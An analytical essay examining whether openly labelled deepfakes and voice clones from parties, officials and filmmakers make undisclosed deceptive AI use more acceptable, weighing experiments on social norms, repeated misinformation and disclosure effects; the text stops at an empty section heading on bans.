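# Whether disclosed uses of deceptive AI by respected institutions make deceptive use more acceptable

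## Which uses are meant, and how a norm can shift

Generative AI can imitate a particular person's voice, show people saying things they never said, and produce faces of people who don't exist. Political parties, advertisers, charities and public bodies use these abilities openly, often with a notice that AI made the result. Fraudsters and some campaigns use them without a notice. People dispute whether the open uses make the hidden ones more acceptable. The question matters for law because most of the 28 US states that had legislated on AI in political ads by March 2026 chose to require disclosure rather than a ban on its use, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

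On 11 March 2026 the Senate campaign arm of the Republican Party, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), released an online ad about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. For most of its 85 seconds, an AI-generated Talarico looks into the camera and reads out social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. He also praises the posts. In the NRSC's transcript, he says "So true, so true" after one about radicalized white men and "Oh I love this one too!" before one about pronouns on business cards. There is no evidence that Talarico made these remarks, as the CNN reporter Daniel Dale points out in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. A narrator calls the ad a dramatic reading. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start, continue in smaller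 and fainter type for more than a minute while the figure talks, and return slightly larger for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, who works on digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that he did not notice the words on first viewing.

The ad helps distinguish three things that people often treat as one. The first is a deceptive capability, an AI ability that can make people believe something false about who is speaking, what happened or whether a person exists, even if nobody uses it that way. The second is a label, a notice on or beside the content that AI made or altered it. The label makes the ad a disclosed use, meaning that its audience learns from a label, announcement or statement that the content comes from AI. The third is deception, which occurs if viewers come away with a false belief that the makers invited.

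A viewer who reads and believes the "AI generated" label could still be misled, because the label does not show which sentences Talarico wrote and which the committee added. The viewer could conclude that he is proud of his old posts in just the way the ad shows. A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad to Dale by saying that these were Talarico's real words, but had no comment on the added ones. Farid thinks that even a real post comes across differently when the candidate seems to read it aloud, so the result can reasonably count as deceptive. The objection to the added remarks seems stronger, since the committee's defence does not address them.

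### Sorting the uses

Definitions of "deepfake" often include deceit. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, adopts a dictionary definition in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) under which a deepfake serves to "misrepresent someone". Most scholars also include deceit. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 papers and found a definition in 659 of them. Of those definitions, 94.7 percent covered deceptive purposes and only 16.7 percent covered non-deceptive ones, with some covering both. If deepfakes are deceptive by definition, a properly labelled deepfake is close to a contradiction, and it is hard to ask how labelled deepfakes affect deceptive ones. It is more useful to define a deepfake without reference to purpose, as AI-made video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. A voice clone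 is a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person.

Two questions then sort most cases: is the audience told, and does the person depicted consent?

The answer to both questions is clearest in the case of Jennifer Wexton, a Democratic congresswoman from Virginia, where it is yes. A neurological disease had left her unable to speak clearly, and the company ElevenLabs built a voice clone from recordings of her old speeches. She explained publicly what it was and used it to address the House of Representatives in July 2024, as ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice* recounts.

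Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, let his office use AI to imitate his voice in automated calls promoting city hiring events. In the calls, the voice spoke Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages he does not speak. The calls did not disclose the imitation, though Adams later described them to reporters. He said that people stopped him in the street to say they had not known he spoke Mandarin (Izaguirre (2023), *Eric Adams’ revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin*). The purpose was harmless enough, but the calls still led some listeners to believe something false.

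The Talarico ad is the reverse case, with a label but no consent. The standard example of a use with neither is the call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. In it, a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer had ordered the call. According to the FCC, the recording cost $150, a broadcasting firm placed 9,581 calls, and the penalty was $6 million.

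Wexton's voice and the fake Biden voice were made with the same company's software. A developer cannot easily sell the capability for one purpose and withhold it for the other, so its usage policy, the rules for what customers may do with its products, matters a great deal.

Labeling a deepfake doesn't mean that the person depicted consented to it, so consent is a separate question. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that people have an interest in authority over who does what with their likeness, and that a deepfake can wrong them by overriding that authority even if nobody suffers harm, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without damaging anything. His test case is a pornographic deepfake that only its maker could ever know about, and he concedes that he has reached a stalemate with readers who see nothing wrong with it. It is less clear how far the argument extends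 to politicians, whom satirists have always drawn without asking. But it explains why someone could object to the Talarico ad even if the label had filled half the screen.

The scheme does not classify every case cleanly. "Told" is a matter of degree, as Farid's experience shows, and whether labels change what viewers believe is a separate empirical question. The consent question also doesn't apply to a virtual influencer, an invented person, drawn or AI-generated, who has social media accounts and promotes products or ideas. Liu and colleagues count wholly synthetic people as deepfakes, but it is clearer to treat them separately because the only question that applies to them is what the audience knows.

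### How a norm weakens while opinions stay put

The worry about disclosed uses concerns norms, and psychologists distinguish two kinds. A descriptive norm is what people believe others do, and an injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) drew this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* and tested it with litter. They put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. When they had strewn the floor with rubbish beforehand, 41 percent of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11 percent when they had swept it clean. The two conditions differed in the evidence of what other people did there, not in society's disapproval of littering.

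A single visible breach might instead strengthen a norm. In the clean garage, drivers who had just seen someone drop a handbill littered less than those who had not (6 percent against 14). People also littered less on an amusement park path with one piece of litter than on a clean one (10 percent against 18), though about 40 percent littered on the dirtiest paths. Cialdini and colleagues had predicted the dip, reasoning that one conspicuous breach reminds people how well everyone else behaves. However, neither drop was statistically significant by itself, and in a 2021 replication described in FORRT's *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter, even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. It therefore remains uncertain whether an isolated, much-criticized deepfake would reinforce the norm against faking, but the evidence that a norm weakens as visible breaches accumulate is much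 firmer.

A norm can shift without anyone changing their mind about right and wrong. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) show how in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. They recruited 1,600 people around Pittsburgh and truthfully told some that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016 and others that Hillary Clinton had won the county. They offered each person a small payment for authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration organization, and led half of them to think that other participants might learn what they decided.

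| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

The news of Trump's win hardly changed private behaviour, but it removed the reluctance to be seen donating. Participants who heard the news also guessed that more of their neighbours held anti-immigrant views (50.1 percent on average, against 42.6). These guesses are weaker evidence because participants gave them after deciding on the donation. In a further experiment with about 1,800 Democrats, Bursztyn and colleagues found that people were more generous to a public donor from an area Trump had won, presumably because they could attribute the donation to local pressure.

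A norm that rests on expected disapproval therefore lasts only as long as people expect that disapproval. It can fail even when most people privately reject a practice, if they wrongly believe that most others accept it and act accordingly, a condition known as pluralistic ignorance. Campaigns may be exposed to something like this. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, cites research from November 2025 which found that political actors had been wary of generative AI because they feared how the media and the public would react.

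Institutions can shift such expectations. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck followed 1,063 people through the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, people thought after the ruling that others had become more supportive, but their own opinions did not reliably change. This is the best support for the idea that a respected body's conduct has special influence. Still, an attack ad differs from a court ruling, which is an explicit judgment by an authority that stands above the parties.

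### The claim as a chain

The claim under examination is that when a respected institution openly uses deceptive AI, observers change their view of what is normal, and some of them then use it without disclosure, which causes harm.

This process can fail at the start if observers do not respect the institution or do not notice that it disclosed the use. Republican campaigns see the Republican committee as an authority, but Democratic campaigns see it as an opponent. A viewer who misses the faint type in the corner will think the video is an undisclosed fake or, worse, that it is real.

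The step from observing to revising is the most doubtful, because it depends on what people take the new normal to be. In the litter experiments, people who saw littering littered themselves, but here people who see a labelled fake are supposed to become readier to make or forgive an unlabelled one. They might instead learn that fakes are acceptable as long as they are labelled. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Dale something similar, that campaigns seem to be treating synthetic media less as something to hide and more as something they can use openly if they tell viewers. The experiments on norms do not show which of the two lessons people would learn.

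Even people who now think faking is common may not do it themselves, if the law, their employer or the risk of exposure holds them back. Others never cared what was normal. Undisclosed use does exist. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) reports that researchers had counted 220 AI-generated political ads by 11 October 2026, and Franz and Ridout's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) reports that many such ads do not disclose the AI. But the existence of undisclosed use doesn't show what led to it.

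Finally, an undisclosed fake may do little damage. Tuquero notes that AI did not play an outsized part in spreading misinformation during the 2024 US election, and that people who wanted to mislead mostly used older methods. Harm can also occur without the earlier steps, as when a fraudster who has never seen a labelled deepfake clones a voice.

### The precedent questions

Four questions, the precedent questions, help to test the claim on a particular case:

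1. Did the disclosed use come first?
2. Did later users know of it?
3. Did they use the same method?
4. Would they have acted anyway?

A yes to the question about timing shows only that one use came before the other. Imitation is plausible if the later user knew of the earlier use and used the same method. Only a no to the last question shows that the earlier use caused the later one, and that answer is by far the hardest to get.

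The order of events is weak evidence of influence, because events that follow one another often have a common cause. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that when connected people behave alike, observation cannot in general separate copying from the tendency of similar people to associate, or from the effect of their individual traits, without strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that a shared environment can affect everyone in a network at once. For deepfakes, that environment includes the price and quality of the tools. Suppose a better video generator comes out in January, a careful campaign publishes a labelled fake in February, and a reckless one publishes an unlabelled fake in March. Both campaigns may simply have bought the same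 product, even though the dates suggest that the first fake set a precedent for the second.

The two sets of automated calls described above illustrate the difficulty. Adams told reporters about his cloned voice in October 2023, and Kramer's fake Biden calls went out three months later. That order is consistent with Adams having influenced Kramer, and the methods were similar, though Adams cloned his own voice and Kramer cloned someone else's. But the order doesn't show whether Kramer had heard of the mayor's calls, and he could have obtained a convincing recording for $150 just as easily if Adams had never used a cloned voice.

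Rivalry makes the last question even harder. Kreps expects "competitive boundary-pushing", in which campaigns adopt a tactic after a rival demonstrates it because they fear falling behind. Those campaigns would be imitating the rival, and the rival's use would even have caused theirs, without anyone changing their view of what is acceptable.

There are three competing views of how disclosed use affects deceptive use. The first is that openly labelled fakes from respected users weaken the norm against deception. Daniel Schiff, a researcher at Purdue University, raised a similar concern when he told Reuters that it is harmful for campaigns to "continue normalising this". The second is that open labelling builds a better norm, under which audiences come to expect a notice and see unlabelled fakes as cheating. The third is that cost and incentives drive misuse whatever respected users do. Its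 proponents can cite Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen, whom Tuquero quotes as saying that such falsehoods once required a full movie studio.

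## The view that openly labelled fakes weaken the norm against deception

People who worry about norm erosion think labelled fakes can do damage even when they fool nobody, because they change what people expect of each other. A label can correct what a viewer believes about one video, but it may not affect those expectations at all. The strongest version of the argument starts with campaigns' rules about AI, which are new and mostly unwritten, so they hold only as long as campaigns expect disapproval for breaking them. When a party committee openly makes a video of an opponent saying things he never said, it shows everyone that the committee expects to get away with it. Viewers get used to such videos, rivals feel they must keep up, and a campaign that drops the label has less outrage to fear than it would have had a year earlier.

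People who hold something like this view tend to defend only some steps of the argument. Daniel Schiff's complaint to Reuters about campaigns "normalising" the practice concerns the step from open use to changed expectations. Axios makes the same claim in *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, which says AI attack ads are "warping the unspoken norms of political campaigns" even though some campaigns disclose them voluntarily. Its evidence is a list of ads, which shows how common the practice has become and the order in which some ads appeared. For instance, after the Republican committee's labelled ad of March 2026, a group aligned with President Trump released one in which Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children. That order doesn't show that the first ad led to the second. It is also debatable whether the committee's ad was the starting point,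 because candidates from both parties in the same Texas race used AI in their primaries.

Interviews with candidates, strategists and technology vendors in the United States, reported in *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (Woolley and Trauthig, 2024), offer more detailed support. Most interviewees said they followed an unwritten code against using AI to spread false content, mislead people about how to vote, or talk to voters without disclosing that it was AI. But they disagreed about what the code covered. Some were excited about avatars that could stand in for a busy candidate, while others called them misleading. They also said people could and would bend the code when they needed to. Many felt compelled to use AI for fear that competitors would outpace them, and staff on federal campaigns said they were watching local and state campaigns to see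 what worked.

These interviews bear on whether campaigns know about precedents, since some evidently study what others have done. They also suggest that the existing norm is fragile, but Woolley and Trauthig think norms fail because people who break them face no consequences, not because of disclosure. They want Congress to require disclosure and to penalize uses such as voter suppression. Anyone who believes that labelled fakes weaken the norm needs other evidence for the middle of the chain, and the best available comes from experiments on other subjects.

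### Repetition makes a falsehood seem less wrong

Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, tested whether people condemn a falsehood less if they have seen it before, even when they know it is false. In their first experiment, 138 Americans saw six actual fake-news headlines about politics four times each and answered filler questions, such as how funny each one was. They then read a notice that fact-checkers had confirmed that none of the events in the next set of headlines had happened. That set contained the six familiar headlines and six new ones, and participants rated how unethical it would be to publish each. Later experiments varied the instructions and how many times participants saw the headlines. One omitted the notice and asked about sharing instead of publishing. Ratings ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning stronger condemnation.

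| Experiment | People | Earlier views | Notice that headlines were false | Familiar headlines | New headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 4 | Yes | 66.4 | 70.4 |
| 2 | 796 | 1 | Yes | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| 3, quick judgement | 761 across both versions | 4 | Yes | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| 3, after listing reasons | as above | 4 | Yes | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| 4 | 296 | 4 | No | 52.8 | 57.4 |

The gaps are small but all in the same direction. False belief does not seem to explain the gaps when participants had the notice. In the first experiment, people rated familiar and new headlines as almost equally inaccurate but were more inclined to "like" and share the familiar ones and less inclined to block an acquaintance who posted them. In the fourth, participants had to choose four headlines to pass on to people in a later study, and they picked an average of 2.25 familiar ones and 1.75 new ones. Without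 the notice, however, familiar headlines also seemed more accurate. When Effron and Raj adjusted for perceived accuracy, liking and popularity, the difference in condemnation fell from 4.6 points to 2.

Later work found the same pattern, which psychologists call the moral repetition effect, in everyday life. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, texted 607 Americans five headlines a day for 15 days. The headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and some came once while others came every day. On the sixteenth day participants rated how unethical the wrongdoing was, whereas Effron and Raj had asked about publishing the headline. Familiar wrongdoings averaged 79.4 out of 100 and new ones 80.9, a difference about half as large as laboratory studies with similar headlines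 had found. Each further view lowered the rating by less than the one before, and the fitted curve implies a drop of roughly half a point each time the number of views doubled.

The main reason seems to be that people felt less angry about familiar wrongdoings, which accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in the statistical model. Familiar wrongdoings also seemed less unusual, which accounted for a smaller share. This second effect matters more here because it amounts to a change in the descriptive norm, but the evidence for it is weaker. Earlier studies had found it only inconsistently, and Pillai and colleagues note that a mediation analysis of this kind cannot demonstrate causation.

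Effron and Raj's result is probably the best single piece of evidence for the erosion view, because it shows that people condemn fake headlines less when they have seen them before, even if they have just read that the headlines are false. But it applies less well to labelled deepfakes than it first appears to, because the experiments compared headlines participants had seen with fake headlines they had not. If exposure had made participants more lenient towards fakes in general, they would have judged the new headlines more leniently too, and the comparison would not have detected the change. The experiments therefore neither show nor rule out the general softening that the erosion view needs, in which a labelled video of Talarico makes people more tolerant of an unlabelled video by someone else. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to extend to different descriptions of the same wrongdoing,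 but they leave that to future tests.

Participants in these experiments also first saw the headlines without the notice, whereas a labelled deepfake carries its label from the first showing. And if repetition works by reducing anger, people must be angry to begin with. Jennifer Wexton's use of a voice clone to address the House gave people little reason for anger, so there seems to be little for repetition to reduce. This explanation applies much better to attack ads than to benign uses.

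People may also be able to recover the lost condemnation. In the third experiment, asking people to think hard and list reasons raised their condemnation by about 4 points overall, while repetition lowered it by about 2. Effron and Raj could not establish that deliberation shrinks the repetition effect. But *Moral deliberation reduces people’s intentions to share headlines*, which covers five experiments with 2,509 social media users, found that people who listed moral reasons for or against sharing became less willing to share fake news, including news flagged as false.

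### Institutions signal what others accept

The repetition effect would work equally well with fakes made by strangers, so it doesn't explain why respected users should matter more. Supporters of the erosion view can explain this by citing the study of the US Supreme Court's 2015 marriage ruling. After the ruling, people thought that others had become more supportive of same-sex marriage, while their own opinions stayed much the same.

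Surveys taken before and after a ruling cannot separate its effect from that of other events in the same weeks, but Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment before the Court decided. They told some of 1,673 participants that experts expected a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage and told others the opposite. Those told to expect a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). The abstract of *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that personal attitudes also shifted in the experiment, but not after the real ruling. Because participants were randomly assigned to the forecasts, the experiment is causal evidence that an institution's expected decision changes what people think others believe. Tankard told the Association for Psychological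 Science that people's opinions are tied to other commitments, such as religious ones, so they revise them less readily than their perceptions of what others think.

An openly faked video from a party committee or a government office might work in a similar way. These organizations have lawyers, press officers and a reputation to lose, so an observer could reasonably infer that they expect the public to accept what they publish.

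A later ruling complicates this. In 2022 the Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*, against majority opinion. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans before a draft of the decision leaked, after the leak, and after the official release. Between the leak and the aftermath of the ruling, estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among people interviewed repeatedly and by 2.0 points across separate samples. We would expect these estimates to fall if people simply took the Court as a guide to public opinion. Clark and colleagues attribute the rise to the extensive coverage of people who opposed the decision.

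That finding also casts doubt on the simplest reading of the marriage study. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, in which members of the same research group compare the two cases, gives two possible explanations for the 2015 shift. People may have trusted the Court to know where opinion was heading, or they may have noticed the parades, the wedding pictures and the White House lit up in rainbow colours. The abortion results favour the second explanation, that people learn what others think mainly by watching their reactions.

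If so, a labelled deepfake from a respected body does not erode the norm by itself, and could even strengthen it if the condemnation is strong and visible enough. The erosion view is most plausible where an institution publishes a fake and it draws little reaction. Partisanship also matters. During the *Dobbs* episode, the Supreme Court's perceived legitimacy fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose among Republicans. An institution that does something divisive may lose influence with people who object but keep it with those who approve. In that case, a party's labelled fakes would loosen standards mostly among its own supporters.

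Both Court studies concern attitudes towards a social question, and neither tested whether anyone adopted a technique. The marriage ruling also gave people information about support for same-sex marriage itself. For the analogy to hold, a labelled fake would have to change beliefs about how people regard a related practice, the use of unlabelled fakes.

### A public event can remove a stigma

In the Pittsburgh experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, news of Trump's local win also changed behaviour, making people more willing to support an anti-immigration group in public. They tentatively estimate that each percentage-point increase in the share of local voters participants believed held anti-immigrant views raised public donations by 2.3 points. In another experiment, they directly changed how popular participants thought anti-Muslim sentiment was and found similar patterns.

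Supporters of the erosion view can make an even stronger case from the companion experiment, in which Democrats gave more to people who had donated publicly in areas Trump had won. The election result did not affect how much they gave private donors, so they seem to have been more lenient because they thought a public donor might only have wanted to fit in.

Similarly, if voters come to think that every campaign makes deepfakes of its opponents, they may blame an unlabelled one on competitive pressure and hold it less against the candidate. Voters who still think deception is wrong could then punish it less, which would matter a great deal for a norm that depends mostly on punishment.

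The mechanism works only if some people already want to do the stigmatized thing and are holding back. The private donations showed that Pittsburgh had such people, but it is less clear that campaigns do. None of the professionals whom Woolley and Trauthig interviewed admitted to using generative AI to mislead or harass people, although most worried that their opponents would. Federal staff kept generative AI away from voters partly because reporters were watching. This could mean that campaign professionals secretly want to deceive, or that they have ordinary scruples and distrust their rivals.

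A more awkward difficulty is that private behaviour in Pittsburgh did not change. Someone who releases an unlabelled fake and hopes nobody will trace it is also acting in private, or trying to. If the analogy is exact, a weaker norm would produce more open fakery and more forgiveness for campaigns whose fakes are discovered, but it would do little to encourage people who are confident of staying hidden. It would affect covert fakers only to the extent that they consider what will happen if someone catches them, which most established campaigns probably do and many fraudsters probably don't.

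### Disclosure can license worse conduct

Another argument is that disclosure may affect the person who discloses. Professionals with a conflict of interest, such as doctors who take money from drug companies, often have to disclose it so that clients can discount their advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment in which Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosure might make the advice worse. Of 147 students, some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The jars held $18.16 on average. The other students were advisers, who examined the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when their estimator guessed high, and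 only some of the estimators were told about this conflict.

| What paid the adviser | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice compared with adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration in the advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, and that they earned less when they knew about the conflict of interest than when they did not.

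Advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure as a tactic, because they expect the listener to discount what they hear. Or they might feel that biased advice is acceptable once the listener has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined each motive separately in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In Loewenstein and colleagues' summary, the evidence for the tactical motive was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down, expecting people to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for licensing was stronger, since participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure preceded it.

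Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or norms softened the bad effects, but reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Political campaigns also have reputations, but a voter who dislikes a party's ads has few alternatives, so it is uncertain how much competition would help here.

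The licensing effect plausibly applies to whoever adds the label. A committee that puts "AI generated" in the corner of the screen may feel freer to have its fake candidate say "So true, so true". But in the experiment, the effect occurred in advisers whose conflict of interest was known to the estimator. It therefore helps explain how labelled fakes could become more misleading, but does not show that a second campaign would leave the label off.

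The study of moral judgements may even count against the erosion view. If people think misleading advice is less wrong after a disclosure, and they reason the same way about deepfakes, they would be lenient towards labelled fakes and still condemn unlabelled ones. Licensing would erode the norm only if this leniency persisted once the label was gone, and nothing in these experiments indicates that it does.

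### What the view predicts

None of the experiments above showed people labelled synthetic media and then asked them to judge somebody else's unlabelled fake. A direct test could randomly assign people to watch either several labelled fakes from an institution they respect or the same messages made without AI, then have them judge or punish an unrelated campaign for using an unlabelled fake. The final fake would have to be new to everyone, so that familiarity with it could not explain the result. If the people who had seen labelled fakes condemned the unlabelled one as strongly as the other group did, the erosion view's central claim would have failed the test.

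Outside the laboratory, the view predicts that unlabelled fakes will spread faster where respected institutions used labelled ones first. Suppose two states have equally competitive elections and the same access to AI tools, but a prominent party committee runs a labelled deepfake early in only one of them. If labelled fakes erode the norm, unlabelled fakes should then spread faster in that state. If cost and incentives drive misuse, they should spread at about the same rate in both states as the tools improve. If open labelling builds a better norm, they should spread more slowly in the state with the labelled deepfake, or be punished more harshly there.

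The experiments also suggest that the effect should be larger among campaigns on the committee's side than among its opponents, and that it should shrink or reverse where the labelled fake caused an outcry. The effect should also appear in voters' leniency towards campaigns whose fakes are exposed, perhaps before it appears in the number of fakes.

Counting the fakes would be difficult because the most successful ones go unrecognized. A state with a well-known labelled deepfake may also have more reporters looking for unlabelled ones, so the number they find would rise even if the true number did not. And a committee is likely to try a new kind of ad in the races it most wants to win, where its rivals also have the strongest reasons to cheat. A convincing comparison would therefore need to show that unlabelled use was growing at a similar rate in both states before the first labelled deepfake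 appeared.

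## The view that open labelling builds a better norm

People who favour open labelling agree with critics that respected users of AI influence what everyone else expects. But they think people who see a labelled fake learn that they may imitate a voice or a face if they say so, and that anyone who does it secretly then looks worse than before.

The fullest institutional version of this view is Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), a voluntary framework that the non-profit wrote with feedback from more than 100 participants in industry, journalism, academia and civil society. It starts from the premise that the same techniques, such as inventing realistic people or showing a real person saying things they did not say, can serve honest or harmful ends. Under the framework, creators may use these techniques but should disclose the AI, especially when knowing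 about it would change how the audience interprets the content. They should also explain how they got the consent of the people depicted, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work. News organizations should label synthetic content so clearly that no reasonable viewer could take it for real. The faint notice on the Talarico ad would probably not meet that standard, since Hany Farid missed it.

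One stated aim of the framework is to align norms and so avoid "a race to the bottom". It is not enforced, because Partnership on AI does not audit or certify anyone. Instead, each of the 18 supporting organizations promised to publish a case study of how it applies the framework, according to Partnership on AI's *Policy Recommendations from Five Case Studies Implementing PAI's Synthetic Media Framework*.

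WITNESS, a human rights organization, helped shape the framework from the start. Its *Building Human Rights Oriented Guidelines for Synthetic Media* (2023) explains that WITNESS wanted the guidelines to reflect threats that at-risk communities around the world had identified. Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework* says WITNESS later contributed a case study on why "even the best-intentioned uses of generative AI still need transparency".

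These points support disclosing whatever one makes, but the claim that labelled fakes make deception rarer goes further. Supporters can argue that honest use gives people an example to follow, that familiarity teaches them what the technology can do, and that a ban would leave the technique to those who ignore bans.

### Honest use as a template

A rule against "deceptive AI" is vague. The campaign professionals whom Woolley and Trauthig interviewed mostly accepted such a rule but could not agree whether it covered a candidate's avatar. A visible practice can make the rule more precise. If every party committee puts a clear notice on its fakes, anyone can point out when a committee leaves it off. Partisans will always argue about whether an ad was misleading, but they can check fairly easily whether it had a notice. Supporters of labelling think a labelled fake strengthens the norm against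 deception, like the swept floor in the litter experiments, while people who worry about erosion think it weakens the norm, like more litter.

*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, from Axios, reports that state Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by a Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked a required label. The Republican answered that the ad was satire. The dispute gives some idea of how labelling could build a norm, since the missing label gave the Democrats a specific complaint. But the complaint rested on a legal requirement, so it is poor evidence that other campaigns' good example had created the expectation. The satire defence also shows that people can still argue about exceptions once the rule is clear.

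A more serious problem is that a template helps people condemn a hidden fake only after someone has found it. Labels on honest fakes could even make the hidden ones harder to find. Suppose 1,000 videos are circulating, 800 genuine and 200 fake. The table compares what happens if honest makers label most of the fakes with what happens if cameras "sign" most of the genuine videos by attaching a cryptographic record of where each video came from.

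| Practice | Videos without a mark | Fakes among them | Chance that an unmarked video is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or signatures | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Makers label 150 fakes | 850 | 50 | 6% |
| Cameras sign 700 genuine videos | 300 | 200 | 67% |

Labels alone give viewers good reason to trust unmarked videos more than before, and the 50 remaining fakes benefit from that trust. Signing authentic videos instead gives viewers reason to trust unsigned ones less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) formally makes the point that once most authentic recordings carry a signature, a missing signature becomes a signal. The template argument is therefore better at explaining why people would blame a hidden fake than why they would notice it. Labelling would still help if it shamed enough makers of the 50 fakes into adding a notice or giving up, but whether it would do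 so is in dispute.

### What made the accepted cases acceptable

Jennifer Wexton's voice clone is about as widely welcomed as any use of this technology, and she did much more than label it. Her staff supplied the recordings, and she typed what the program read out, so both the words and the voice were hers. According to ABC News, only three people had access to the clone.

Wexton also told every audience that the voice was AI-generated. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia Rep. Wexton uses AI-generated voice as medical condition impacts speech* reports that she called it her "new/old AI voice" in the video where she first used it publicly. She gave the House a similar explanation. In Michigan Public's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024), her colleague Don Beyer called it "a good deepfake", then added that it was not really a fake. He was right to correct himself, since Wexton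 was using the voice to say what she meant.

The benefit was also large and easy to understand. Jori Fleisher, who directs a centre for people with Wexton's disease, told ABC News that robotic-sounding speech programs add to the stigma patients face and can lead them to withdraw from other people. She wants patients to record their voices early and insurers to pay for clones. Wexton hoped to be a voice "for Americans facing accessibility challenges".

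This argument is that the technology does some people a great deal of good, which is different from claiming that their example restrains others. Wexton did not present her use of AI as reassurance about other uses. She joked to friends that AI "isn't entirely evil, just mostly" and asked Congress to act against deepfakes. Farid found her story moving but warned that beautiful stories are no reason to ignore the nasty uses. Her speech also could not have influenced the best-known nasty use, the fake Biden calls, which went out six months earlier.

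The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* follows gay people fleeing persecution in Chechnya, who would have been in danger if anyone had recognized them. The filmmakers used AI to replace the subjects' faces with those of volunteers, and told viewers that they had done so and why. Audiences could still see fear or relief on a face, which a blur or a silhouette would have hidden. The people in the film wanted the disguise, and the volunteers had agreed to the use of their faces.

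However, CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, decided against using AI to conceal a source's identity. It described the decision in one of the case studies that Partnership on AI collected.

By contrast, many critics and viewers objected that *Roadrunner*, a documentary about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, had deceived them. After Bourdain's death, its makers used a clone of his voice to speak some lines that he had written but never recorded. The film did not disclose this, and viewers learned of it from the director's interviews. The words really were Bourdain's, the same defence that the Republican committee's side later offered for the Talarico ad, but this did not satisfy the critics because viewers thought they had heard a recording of him.

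Supporters of labelling can plausibly say that a line of text on the screen would have prevented much of this. However, Bourdain was also dead and could not consent, so the case differs from Wexton's in two respects, and comparing them cannot show which mattered more. The case is also weak evidence for the template argument. *Welcome to Chechnya* came out before *Roadrunner*, but that does not show that it shaped critics' response. Audiences expected documentaries not to pass off imitations as recordings long before AI, so critics did not need to learn this from an earlier film. *Welcome to Chechnya*, which used AI openly, may simply have followed an old norm that *Roadrunner* broke.

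### What a ban would do

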